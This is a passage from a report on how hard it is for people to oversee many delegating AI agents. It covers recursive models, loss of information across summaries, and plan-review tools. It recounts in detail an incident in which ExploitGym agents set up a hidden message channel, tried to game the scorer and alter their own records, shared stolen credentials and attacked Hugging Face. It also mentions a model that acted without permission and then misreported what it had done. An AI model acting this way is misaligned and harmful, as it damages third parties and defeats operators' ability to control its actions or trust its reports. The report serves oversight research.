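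These limits do more to protect the company's systems than to help the operator understand what the agent is doing. A log may show a deletion that the sandbox has already reversed or, if the harness is badly set up, one that it hasn't. Read-only actions also have consequences, since reading a password puts it into the record and a web query reveals something to whoever runs the site. An operator also can't count on being able to step in between an agent's decision and its action, because the action may come first.

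### A model that calls itself

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, use recursion to handle text that is too long for a context window. Ordinary compaction assumes that a model can forget some details, which fails when the answer depends on nearly every line. Their system keeps the text outside the model instead:

1. Software stores the whole prompt as a variable in a programming environment.
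2. The main model receives only a description of it, such as its length and opening words.
3. The model writes code to look at parts of the text and cut it into pieces.
4. That code can call the model again on any piece and store the answer in another variable.
5. The main model sees only a short extract of whatever the code prints, then writes more code.
6. When it fills a variable named "Final", the software returns the contents as the answer.

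The calls in the fourth step can sit inside a loop. An agent that has to describe every sub-task in words can start only as many as it has room to write out, but a three-line loop can send the same question about each of 50,000 log entries. This helps an operator in one way, because the loop shows briefly and exactly how the model divided the job and is easier to check than 50,000 separate instructions. But further code can count or combine the answers, so the model may never read most of them, and no person will read them all either.

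The main model in these experiments was OpenAI's GPT-5, and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls. On research questions with 6 to 11 million tokens of documents, more than GPT-5 could take in directly, the recursive system answered 91.3 per cent correctly. Zhang and colleagues also varied the depth of recursion. At depth 0, the model can write code but not call itself. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary model, and at greater depths the model it calls can make its own calls. The scores below show the clearest rise and the clearest fall in their results. The OOLONG-Pairs test requires the model to compare nearly all pairs of entries in a long list.

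| Maximum depth | GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder on questions about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.9 | 66.0 |
| 1 | 58.0 | 56.0 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 54.0 |
| 3 | 76.0 | 44.0 |

Qwen3-Coder, an open model, often made syntax errors in its code, far more than GPT-5 did. With more levels, more of Qwen3-Coder's calls had to write code, so the errors spread down into the sub-calls. An operator who finds a wrong answer at the top of such a system may have to search several levels for the error that caused it.

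The first attempt to divide the task strongly influenced the final score, although models often recovered from a bad start. The first division is therefore a good point for an operator to check, since it is also early and short. In one experiment, hints about how to break up a problem led the model to write out a graph of sub-problems and solve them in turn, and its score rose from 50.6 to 65.6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the cost of sub-calls can explode, and consider guardrails for these systems "highly underexplored".

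Developers can also train a model to recurse without this surrounding code. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), each call opens a new frame that contains only the sub-question, and the model reads only the newest frame. When the call ends, its frame closes and the answer is added to the frame below. The complete sequence still exists, so an operator could read more of it than the model could at any moment. But to judge why the model did something, the operator has to replay the calls and work out which part the model could see at the time.

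### Reports in place of the work

The same gap can exist between two agents. In *SearchSwarm*, a research agent by Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), the main agent writes a brief, and a sub-agent starts with only that brief. The sub-agent searches the web, reads pages and returns a report. The main agent sees the report but none of the steps behind it, so it couldn't tell the operator how the sub-agent reached its conclusion, even if it honestly shared everything it knew.

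How much this leaves out depends on the number of agents and levels. Suppose an agent starts five sub-agents, each of these starts five more, and each of those again starts five. That makes

5 + 25 + 125 = 155 sub-agents.

If each produces a transcript of 200,000 tokens, the record is 31 million tokens long. At 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute, an operator would need

31,000,000 × 0.75 / 250 = 93,000 minutes,

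or 1,550 hours, which is about 39 working weeks. Instead, the operator might read a report of 2,000 tokens from each of the five sub-agents at the top. This takes half an hour and covers 0.03 per cent of the record. The result does not depend much on the exact length of the transcripts. With 64,000 tokens each, the limit for SearchSwarm's sub-agents, the operator would still need almost 500 hours to read everything.

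Most of those 31 million tokens are probably routine, so a good report might contain nearly everything that matters. But each level writes its report from the reports below it. If every summary keeps a relevant fact with probability p, a fact that has to pass through k summaries survives with probability pᵏ. For a fact from the third level and p = 0.9, that is

0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

If the operator reads only the main agent's summary of the five reports, the chance of seeing a given fact from the third level falls to 0.66. If ten such facts matter, the chance that all ten appear in the five reports is about 4 per cent, assuming that summaries omit each one independently.

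Some facts will have a much lower chance than 0.9 of getting into each summary. A sub-agent that has to find idle machines will report which machines are idle. It has less reason to mention that it used a borrowed password to look, because its parent didn't ask about passwords. If such a detail has a 50% chance of getting into each summary, it reaches the operator from the third level one time in eight.

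Removing levels of delegation means fewer facts are lost, but the operator has more to read. If all 155 sub-agents report directly to the operator, a fact passes through only one summary, but the reports take fifteen and a half hours to read. Lan and colleagues make a version of this trade-off in SearchSwarm, which allows only one level of delegation because sub-agents have no tool for starting others. A fact passes through a sub-agent's report and the main agent's answer, so with p = 0.9 it survives with probability 0.81.

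They also require a sub-agent to cite a specific web address for every important conclusion, so that the main agent, and later the user, can check it. This is better than an unsupported summary because checking one conclusion takes minutes and doesn't require reading the whole transcript. It works only if the citations are genuine. When preparing their training data, Lan and colleagues had to remove runs that cited nonexistent sources. Even a genuine citation doesn't show how the agent behaved while reaching its finding. In the cloud case, a link to a usage log could prove that machine 7 was idle, but not how the sub-agent gained access to the log.

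The briefs may be just as useful to an operator. Lan and colleagues tell the main agent to explain why a sub-task matters, what it already knows and what it has ruled out. They do this to save sub-agents from repeating work, but it also lets an operator read how each sub-task serves the larger aim before the sub-agent starts. The trained system scored 68.1 on BrowseComp, compared with 43.4 for the model it started from. That score measures the answers, so it doesn't show how much easier the work became to supervise.

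### Do managers face the same problem?

A head of department doesn't read everything that 155 employees write. She reads reports, asks questions and looks into a few things herself. If hospitals and banks can run this way, perhaps operators don't need to know more about their agents than she knows about her employees.

Operators have some advantages over managers. One Useful Thing, a newsletter by a teacher of management, argued in autumn 2026 that much of management exists because people have ambitions, forget things and guard information, while agents don't compete for promotion or protect their territory. An operator may also have a transcript of each agent's reasoning, which no manager has for an employee. But the newsletter does not conclude that agents can be trusted to want what their operators want, and it mentions GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI shelved after it acted without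 permission in tests and then misreported what it had done. An employee who did this would be very hard to supervise through reports.

Other problems of human organisations also apply to AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the span of control, the number of people one manager can supervise effectively. They regard it as crucial to find how many AI agents a human expert can oversee without making too many mistakes. They also describe a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. In a long chain of delegation, agents can pass on small misunderstandings at every step without questioning them. For example, a team might ask for savings that disturb no service, the main agent might tell a sub-agent to stop machines with no traffic, and the next agent down might stop everything that has been quiet for a week, including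 the machine that runs the monthly payroll.

An employee might notice the payroll server and ask about it. But people at the bottom of a hierarchy sometimes keep quiet, which Tomašev and colleagues attribute partly to large differences in authority. They expect models to be reluctant to speak up too, but because training inclines them to follow instructions and please whoever gives them. Two departments with different habits also give a manager two fairly independent chances of hearing about a fact they both come across, whereas two copies of one model may leave it out for the same reason.

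The biggest difference between managing a department and overseeing agents is probably speed. A department takes months to produce what 155 agents might finish in an afternoon, and a good manager uses those months to notice delays, hear complaints and change course. Operators, like managers, don't have to read everything, but reports are much less useful if the work is over before anyone has read them. Making agents wait at important points gives operators some time to respond, but it gives up part of the speed the agents were meant to provide. Other models could also read the transcripts, but operators would need some reason to trust those models.

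### What the extra agents buy

Companies accept these difficulties because more agents are supposed to do better work, or do it sooner. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that in the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the largest improvement came from moving from one agent to ten, and gains beyond ten were much smaller. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than groups of 10 and 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

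Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, describes this kind of return with a number from economics, λ, which is 1 if extra workers never slow one another down and lower if they do. In the usual form of the model, N workers are N^λ times as fast as one. According to Understanding AI, Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, similar to human teams. On those figures, a group of 100 would finish a job 3.2 to 5 times as fast as a group of 10. If each agent writes at a constant rate, the larger group would also produce two to three times as much text in total, and the operator would have a fifth to a third as much time to read it.

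Several studies find that teams of agents produce no better results than a single agent when both use the same amount of computation. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes tests of five kinds of team, in which a single agent with the same budget was almost always at least as good. The researchers attribute this to handovers between agents, each of which risks losing information, just as passing information to an operator does. They used older models and only two benchmarks, both of multi-step reasoning. But *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found much the same on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation. Even when the team had two to three times as much computation, it and the single agent both succeeded 73.9 per cent of the time. *Capable language models can outgrow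 the benefits of collaboration* (2026) compared 260 configurations with the same tools and budgets, and its title suggests a similar conclusion.

Results for newer models depend on the task and on how well the main agent delegates. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 166 office and research tasks. Delegation usually cost more. It made most of the open models faster and more successful, but it made the two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, slower and less successful. In 77 of the tasks, a single agent was efficient enough, so any sub-agent added work for both the company and its operator. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams of about five wrote better programs than single agents, with the largest gains on easy tasks. However, teams that had to wait for one another's results took 3.5 to 3.8 times as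 long.

A paper by Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, published on 17 September 2026, provides the best evidence that teams of agents can do something a lone agent can't. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, teams scored higher on certain benchmarks even when single agents had plenty of time and resources, and on one task only the team finished. The advantage was greatest on long tasks where agents could check their progress. Whether this holds beyond a few examples is an open question, according to the newsletter.

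In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), ten separate teams of ten agents beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent on all four tasks that allowed the comparison. The large team's score fell on every task when it grew from 64 to 100 agents. This is encouraging for operators because only the best team's answer counts, so they need to read only ten agents' transcripts to follow the plan behind it, as long as the other ninety worked where they could not change anything important.

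The most famous large group of agents is the one OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI announced a proof in September 2026. One Useful Thing reports that the agents sent about 2.7 million messages during the 88-hour run. At ten seconds a message, one person would need 7,500 hours to read them all, so keeping up with the run would have taken 85 people reading without a break.

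It isn't clear that OpenAI needed all 10,000 agents in the run. Noam Brown, who leads its work on multi-agent systems, said in an interview reported by Understanding AI that he had no evidence that it did. He said a thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tested this because such experiments are so expensive. He gave most of the credit to the underlying model and said, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." Brown has a commercial interest in the model seeming strong, but he is also playing down the importance of his own work.

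A mathematical proof can be checked afterwards without following the 2.7 million messages, and agents working on one cannot easily delete anyone's backups. The infrastructure team has neither advantage. It also has less need for speed, since its cloud bill is monthly. Ten agents working overnight would probably save it about as much money as a hundred working for two hours, and would leave it ten transcripts to review instead of a hundred.

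## Plans that form between agents

The infrastructure team may read the transcripts of ten agents and still not know what the agents are about to do. If the agents can leave one another messages, they can form a distributed plan, with sub-goals, assignments and rules spread over many agents so that no single transcript contains the whole plan. When a coordinator divides up a job, its transcript usually records who is supposed to do what, but a distributed plan may have no such record.

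Suppose the sub-agents in the twelve cloud accounts share a file of notes. The agent in account 3 writes that it would like to move its old backups somewhere cheaper. The agent in account 7 replies that it might have room, and that anyone who moves files there should delete the originals. After waiting an hour for replies, the agent in account 9 proposes that an agent may do anything it has announced unless somebody objects within ten minutes. The others adopt the rule. Account 3's original backups will now be deleted if its agent announces the move, account 7 has room, and nobody objects in time, although no agent has written this down.

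Suppose the team thinks each of these two conditions has a 50% chance of holding. The chance of the deletion is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the team reads in one transcript that account 7 has room, the chance rises to 0.5. To be more certain, the team has to look for an objection in the other transcripts. If there were ten such conditions, each known to a different agent, the team could read nine transcripts, find nine conditions met, and still have only a 50% chance of predicting correctly whether the deletion would happen.

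### Readable logs, unreadable system

In their framework for multi-agent systems, Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight illegibility" for cases where reviewers can read what each agent did but can't tell what the system as a whole was doing. They say this happens because planning takes place across many contexts and handoffs, and no log holds the full chain of reasoning. They wrote the framework for the Australian government's industry department in August 2026, but it doesn't commit the government to any policy.

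They treat this problem separately from oversight saturation, in which agents act faster than people can review their actions. The notes in the cloud example might fit on one page, so the team could have this problem without saturation. Hiring more reviewers helps with saturation, but if ten people each read one agent's log, each person learns only the information that agent had.

Reid and colleagues suggest testing for illegibility by asking reviewers to reconstruct finished jobs, then measuring how accurate they are, how long they take and which handoffs they miss. They also suggest giving overseers a graph of how information flows between agents. Such a graph can cover only known channels, and in July 2026 agents at OpenAI created a channel of their own.

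### How isolated agents found one another

On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved in the incident ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

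*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt did the work for METR, which evaluates AI models, with Greenblatt on contract from Redwood Research. They had to leave most of the reading to AI systems they found unreliable, so many of their numbers are estimates. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day.

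Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness gave no way of reaching the flag. ExploitGym's developers had not intended this, but estimate that it affects 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI identified 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were more likely to join the discussion when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

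All the agents could install software from a shared internal store called Artifactory. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841, had an impossible task. It noticed that other agents were using the store and that it could leave messages there by creating folders and putting the messages in their names. On the evening of 8 July, it posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

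### From passing a test to attacking a company

The attack served an aim that OpenAI had assigned, but only through a series of sub-goals that the agents set for themselves:

1. Pass the task.
2. The task is impossible as set, so get the scorer, the program that marks the answer, to accept a pass anyway.
3. The scorer will check how the agent obtained its flag, so find out how the scorer works.
4. Records of other runs might show this, so get into private datasets on Hugging Face.
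5. Those datasets are closed to outsiders, so find credentials, and then gain deeper access to the company's systems.

The third step rested on a mistaken belief about how the test was scored. Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so an agent could have submitted it and passed. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Some tried to alter the records of their own runs to satisfy this imagined check, with limited success.

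The belief spread because agents passed it on as established fact. Reid and colleagues describe a smaller case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The ExploitGym agents had better grounds for their belief, since it came from a real paper, but nobody was there to correct them.

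An agent's false belief makes its plan harder to follow for people who know the truth. Anyone at OpenAI who knew that the scorer checked only the flag had little reason to expect that agents would keep looking for a way past the scorer once they had the flag. Predicting the attack would have required knowing both what the agents wanted and what they wrongly believed.

The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI describes agents that were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think learning about the scorer mattered more. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found between three and four motives per agent on average. By its classification, 97 agents were interested in the scorer, 89 were interested in solutions or records of other runs, 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, 44 were exploring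 opportunistically and 21 wanted to help other agents. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. Nobody checked these classifications in detail, and the two main motives are hard to separate because the same dataset could serve both.

Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. JAN183411, an agent that became one of the attack's leaders, reasoned that other agents' logs might contain something new and that it had plenty of budget left to help others. The agents' reasoning often did not connect the sub-goal to the task, and that connection is what an operator most needs to see.

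The sub-goals also passed from agent to agent. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 came across a closed dataset on Hugging Face and asked on the message board whether anyone had credentials. About a day later, another agent, 38148c, found some that worked and posted them. Early on 11 July, it discovered how to read files from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon, JAN183411 gained the ability to run its own commands on the servers. A large share of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

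Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that results from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. The attack does not quite fit, since posting other people's credentials was plainly wrong by itself. But the agent that found the credentials was neither the one that first sought the dataset nor the one that led the attack.

### An organisation with no top level

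The organisation that Wijk and colleagues describe had no top-level agent, but people who heard about the attack looked for a chain of command. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports one question about whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking or its sub-agents had drifted away from its values.

The nearest thing to one was an agent that joined about ten hours after the message board began. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, so PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The successor reasoned that it should build a way to delegate rather than try to own everything. It then sent hundreds of assignments, most of them for projects to get past the scorer.

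While it was active, the successor sent roughly 10 per cent of all the assignments on the board. Its share was nearer 20 per cent on 9 July and had fallen to about 5 per cent by 11 July. It influenced more work than it assigned directly, because agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of them to others. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with the successor. Because the sample was so small, the true share of agents could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 48 per cent.

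The successor did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. JAN183411 and an agent called LILY were among those that divided the attackers into "lanes". The successor also sent some assignments, in case Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs the agents were supposed to exploit. It seemed to lose interest when nobody found a connection.

One of the successor's projects began before the successor was involved. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not watch the scorer. On 9 July, an agent called 49903 proposed that agents near the end of their runs should leave something behind to report on the scorer afterwards. A few tried this and learned little. 49903 prepared its own attempt but removed it after deciding that the risk to its task was too great. The successor later read the early reports and told other agents to recruit volunteers. On 11 July, one volunteer,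 with advice from about a dozen agents, sent back part of the command that started the scorer. An operator who had read only 49903's transcript would have concluded that the plan was over.

Agents that volunteered for such experiments risked failing their own tasks, sometimes under pressure from other agents. When one agent hesitated to give up its remaining budget, another told it that the result would "save hundreds" and asked it to honour its commitment. The first agent apparently agreed. An operator who assumed that every agent was trying to pass its own test would have thought this very unlikely. Reading the agent's transcript would have corrected that assumption, but the operator would also have needed to read the work of the agents that had asked for the experiment to judge whether it was likely to help anyone.

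### Rules the agents made for themselves

Agents on the board soon needed ways to avoid interfering with one another. By the evening of 9 July, the list of messages had grown to 14 megabytes. One agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave replies for it, and announced this on the board, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, a different agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time others copied it. Wijk and colleagues counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes by 13 July.

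Agents also wrote "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone, "VETO" to block a proposal and "owner" to show which agent was responsible. In one case, a team had placed a file in shared storage, and only its owner, B, was supposed to write there. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Another member, D, had a copy. D looked up how long an earlier team had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown and replaced the file when no veto came. B later returned, thanked D for taking over and took charge of monitoring the file.

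A person reading D's transcript would see the countdown and then the action. D acted partly because no agent objected, so to judge whether D had followed the rules, the reader would also have to know which agents could have objected, whether they had seen the announcement and how long they normally had to reply.

The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky action and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, which was too short for any reply. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response, so some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically to let readers check who wrote them. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, but they signed only 429 messages, less than 1 per cent of the text messages on the board. In at least one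 case, an agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The rules occasionally restrained the agents. One had found a way to send e-mail and asked the others for consent or a veto before writing to the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the message because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied. Neither asked a human, so the agents on the board were doing part of the operator's job. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling people what was going on, and none in which it did.

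### Why the messages were so short

PHASEONE10841's first request for help read zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA. The "zz" put it near the top of a list sorted in reverse alphabetical order. "PHASEONE" came from the name of the program the agent had to exploit, and "ARV010841" identified the weakness. "No consumer" meant that no other part of the program used the output that the weakness affected, so the weakness could not lead to the flag.

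Folder names left little room for explanation, but agents often seemed to understand messages like this at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared much of the context because they were instances of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. A message only has to supply what its reader doesn't already know. If an agent with a similar task can think of four reasons why a weakness might be useless, two bits of information are enough to tell it which one applies. An investigator choosing among 1,024 possible meanings needs ten bits, and the sender has no reason to include the other eight.

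The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of some project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was part of an agent's name. Familiar words could also mislead them, because the same word could have different meanings. An agent called itself "poisoned" after seeing a flag obtained in the wrong way, because it expected the scorer to count this against it. In a message instructing a team to "PREPARE_POISON", the word referred to loading altered programs into the software store, which is closer to how security engineers use it.

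The limits of the channel and the agents' shared context explain most of the shorthand's brevity. It does not seem to have been a secret code, since investigators rarely found agents reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. An operator would still have had trouble reading the messages in time.

Researchers have studied languages that machines invent since at least the 1990s, when Luc Steels, a Belgian computer scientist, had artificial agents play naming games in which they came to agree on words without a central dictionary. In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained two programs to bargain over books, hats and balls. When both programs learned from reward at the same time, their messages drifted away from human language. The same year, *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, by Kottur and colleagues, showed that two agents with a large vocabulary could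 succeed at a guessing game by giving each object its own arbitrary symbol. They developed separate words for properties such as colour and shape only when the researchers restricted the agents' vocabulary and memory.

In Steels's games and Kottur's, the agents gave meanings to symbols that had none, whereas the agents on the message board began with English and technical terms and left out whatever their peers could fill in. An investigator who finds the missing context can usually read these messages, which makes them easier to interpret than the invented symbols. Starting from existing language also lets such a shorthand form in a few hours, without further training.

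### Was the plan emergent?

The content of the plan was clearly emergent, since nobody at OpenAI told the agents to investigate the scorer or attack Hugging Face. It is less clear whether the plan's structure was emergent, because OpenAI had trained its models to work together.

Agents normally communicate through an official tool that lets an agent start sub-agents and exchange messages with them. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels even without the tool, and that training had reinforced this. In May, for example, an agent that could not access a protein database left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it. Others found such notes and began to leave their own. In one training run for the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents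 sharing data they were not supposed to share, became much more common.

The agents that looked for peers in July were therefore probably repeating a habit that reward had strengthened. Their use of mailboxes, owners and signatures also has clear precedents in how human programmers work, which the agents would have seen in their training data. The plan can still count as emergent, because nobody rewarded them for dividing the work in this particular way or for attacking this company.

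A description of the group can also overstate its abilities. Agents repeatedly made wrong predictions about when their environments would reset. They never found a general way past the scorer during the period that Wijk and colleagues examined, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The investigators also warn that the AI systems they used may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

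The word "swarm", one agent's name for the group, is misleading for a similar reason. It suggests many identical members following simple rules, with none in charge. The board had coordinators, recruiters and reluctant volunteers, and at least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. The word is still partly apt, because more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began soon joined it, and only 25 of the 100 agents sampled from the busiest hour had a direct assignment as one of their reasons. Most seem to have joined because the work looked useful and others were already doing it. The attack is probably best described as several overlapping plans with a common aim, some of which an agent coordinated for a day or two.

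### What people could have seen

OpenAI's staff had come across parts of this before July. On 27 June, an alert led them to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already using Artifactory as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity brought Artifactory down. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents were not aware at the time of the board or of how important the agents' communication was. The company noticed the new activity only on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and connected it to the attack the next day.

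Stopping much of the plan did not require understanding all of it. Many agents wrote openly that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one gave as its reasons for continuing "task impossible, peers doing it". OpenAI later tested its automatic reviewer, which checks certain tool calls before they run, on records from the incident, and reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research systems were. But a reviewer can detect that a command is about to run on another company's server without any information about the scorer or the successor's assignments. There would have been much less reason for it to flag PHASEONE10841's first message, which only asked for help.

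## Asking for the plan before the action

OpenAI's automatic reviewer can block a dangerous command just before it runs, but by then the agent has already decided what to do. An operator can also require the agent to state its plan before it acts. The cloud team would then read "get access to the other eleven accounts" while the agent still had access to only one.

A plan like this protects the team only if somebody judges it well and the agent then follows it. In experiments, people have been poor at judging plans, and agents have not always followed them. Software can do part of the judging more strictly than people do, and developers can train models to work in ways that are easier to check, but both approaches have drawbacks.

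### Plan graphs that people can edit

He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, built a planning tool called AMBIPOM. A language model divides a task among agents that specialise in code, mathematics, web search and everyday reasoning, and the tool draws the result as a plan graph. Each box is a sub-task with an agent assigned to it, and each link shows that one sub-task needs another's output. Users can change the graph before anything runs. The researchers describe these changes along three axes:

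- Mode is how the user makes the change. A structural change edits the graph directly, while a semantic change tells the planner in words what to do.
- Scope is how much of the plan the change can affect, either the whole plan or a part that the user has selected.
- Level is the size of the edit. A low-level edit adds, alters or deletes one box or link, while a high-level edit merges several boxes or splits one.

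Suppose the cloud agent's graph contains the boxes "get access to all accounts", "list idle machines" and "shut them down". The team could delete the first box, which is a structural, low-level change. Or it could select that box and write "ask the security team for read-only access", which is a semantic change with a targeted scope. AMBIPOM handles the second case as

P′ = planner(S₀, Δ) ⊕ (P₀ \ S₀),

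where P₀ is the old plan, S₀ the selected part and Δ the team's comment. The planner rewrites only S₀, and the sign ⊕ means that the tool fits the new part back into the rest. Everything outside the selection stays as it was.

A graph like this is most useful to an operator for following the agent's next steps. It also helps a little to explain why the agent has a sub-goal, since the links lead to the later step that uses its result. But the links would look the same if the agent also had the goal of collecting passwords. The "get access" box doesn't limit how much access the agent gets. The operator also can't tell where it is safe to stop the agent unless somebody has marked the irreversible steps.

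Thirteen people from an industrial research lab used AMBIPOM and a simpler version of it to correct plans that might contain errors. The simpler version allowed only low-level edits and comments on the whole plan. AMBIPOM's extra tools saved effort, but participants produced slightly better plans without them. Ten of the 13 usually inspected and repaired a plan before running it, while the other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to change. Participants considered comments on the whole plan risky because the planner might spoil parts that were already right.

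Participants also checked the tool's edits less carefully as they came to trust them, and towards the end of sessions that lasted up to 171 minutes, tired participants accepted plausible results without verifying them. The group was small and knew language models well, so the study can't show how common this is. But an operator who receives a tidy plan from a usually reliable agent has less reason to look for errors than these participants, who had been asked to find them.

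He, Kim and colleagues also tested how well a language model revises a plan when a person tells it what to fix. They damaged 200 correct plans to produce 1,150 faulty ones. On the mathematics problems, plans that the model rewrote in full gave the right answer 84 per cent of the time. When the model instead wrote a list of individual edits, which a person can inspect one by one, 53 of the 250 lists contained an edit that the software couldn't carry out. The remaining lists led to the right answer only 55 per cent of the time, since an early mistake could spoil the edits after it. An operator can avoid most of this loss of accuracy by letting the model rewrite the whole plan and using ordinary software to show what changed.

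### How much is a user's trust worth?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether working on a plan makes people better judges of it. The 248 participants used an agent based on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, for six simulated tasks such as paying off a credit card and booking a flight. Three of the six plans were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and about half could approve or correct each action as the agent carried the plan out. There were four groups, since participants could have both of these options, either one, or neither.

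The researchers counted a participant's trust as calibrated if the participant trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. In all four groups, trust was calibrated about half the time, so editing the plans made no difference. The results for single tasks show how little people's trust depended on the plan. In the two groups that could not edit, about 87 per cent of participants on average trusted a correct plan, and about 87 per cent trusted a flawed one. The ratio of the two likelihoods is

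P(trust | correct) / P(trust | flawed) = 0.87 / 0.87 = 1,

so a participant's "yes" carried no information about the plan. If half of all plans are flawed, half of the plans that such people trust will be flawed too.

One of the flawed plans put two currency trades into a single step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a trade. Participants who could edit the plan could have fixed this, but only 10 to 13 per cent of them got both trades done. Editing also damaged plans that had been correct. Average plan quality fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale, and participants who edited reported more mental effort and frustration.

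Current models write much better plans than GPT-3.5 did, so people will have fewer flaws to miss. But the remaining flaws are probably harder to see, and someone who has accepted fifty good plans has little reason to read the next one closely. The study also tested only whether a plan would produce the right outcome, so a plan to cut the cloud bill by using a borrowed password could pass.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Microsoft Research in which the user must accept the agent's plan before work begins. The agent shows the plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The developers could have used plans written as computer programs, which are more flexible but harder for users to understand.

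In one test of Magentic-UI, a second language model acted as the user, and the share of research questions the system answered correctly rose from 30.3 to 51.9 per cent. That model had a human-written solution plan for every question and gave its own answer when the agent gave none. The gain therefore shows how much good advice can help an agent, but not how well people catch a bad plan.

Twelve real people also tried the tool, running three tasks at once. They liked being able to edit plans, mostly to add their own preferences. Their checking ranged from reviewing every screenshot to glancing at the results. One participant noticed the agent looking for an aquarium's ticket prices on an unofficial website and said this defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway.

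### What happens after the plan is accepted

An agent may deviate from the plan its operator accepted. Several people who tried Magentic-UI found that it followed their plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it had not adopted their changes. One said that the agent seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do".

An agent can also make mistakes when carrying out a correct plan. In the travel task of He, Demartini and Gadiraju, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Only 3 to 6 per cent of participants who could not intervene while the agent worked got a correct result, compared with 22 to 23 per cent of those who could. Reading the plan more carefully would not have helped, because the agent made the mistake while carrying it out.

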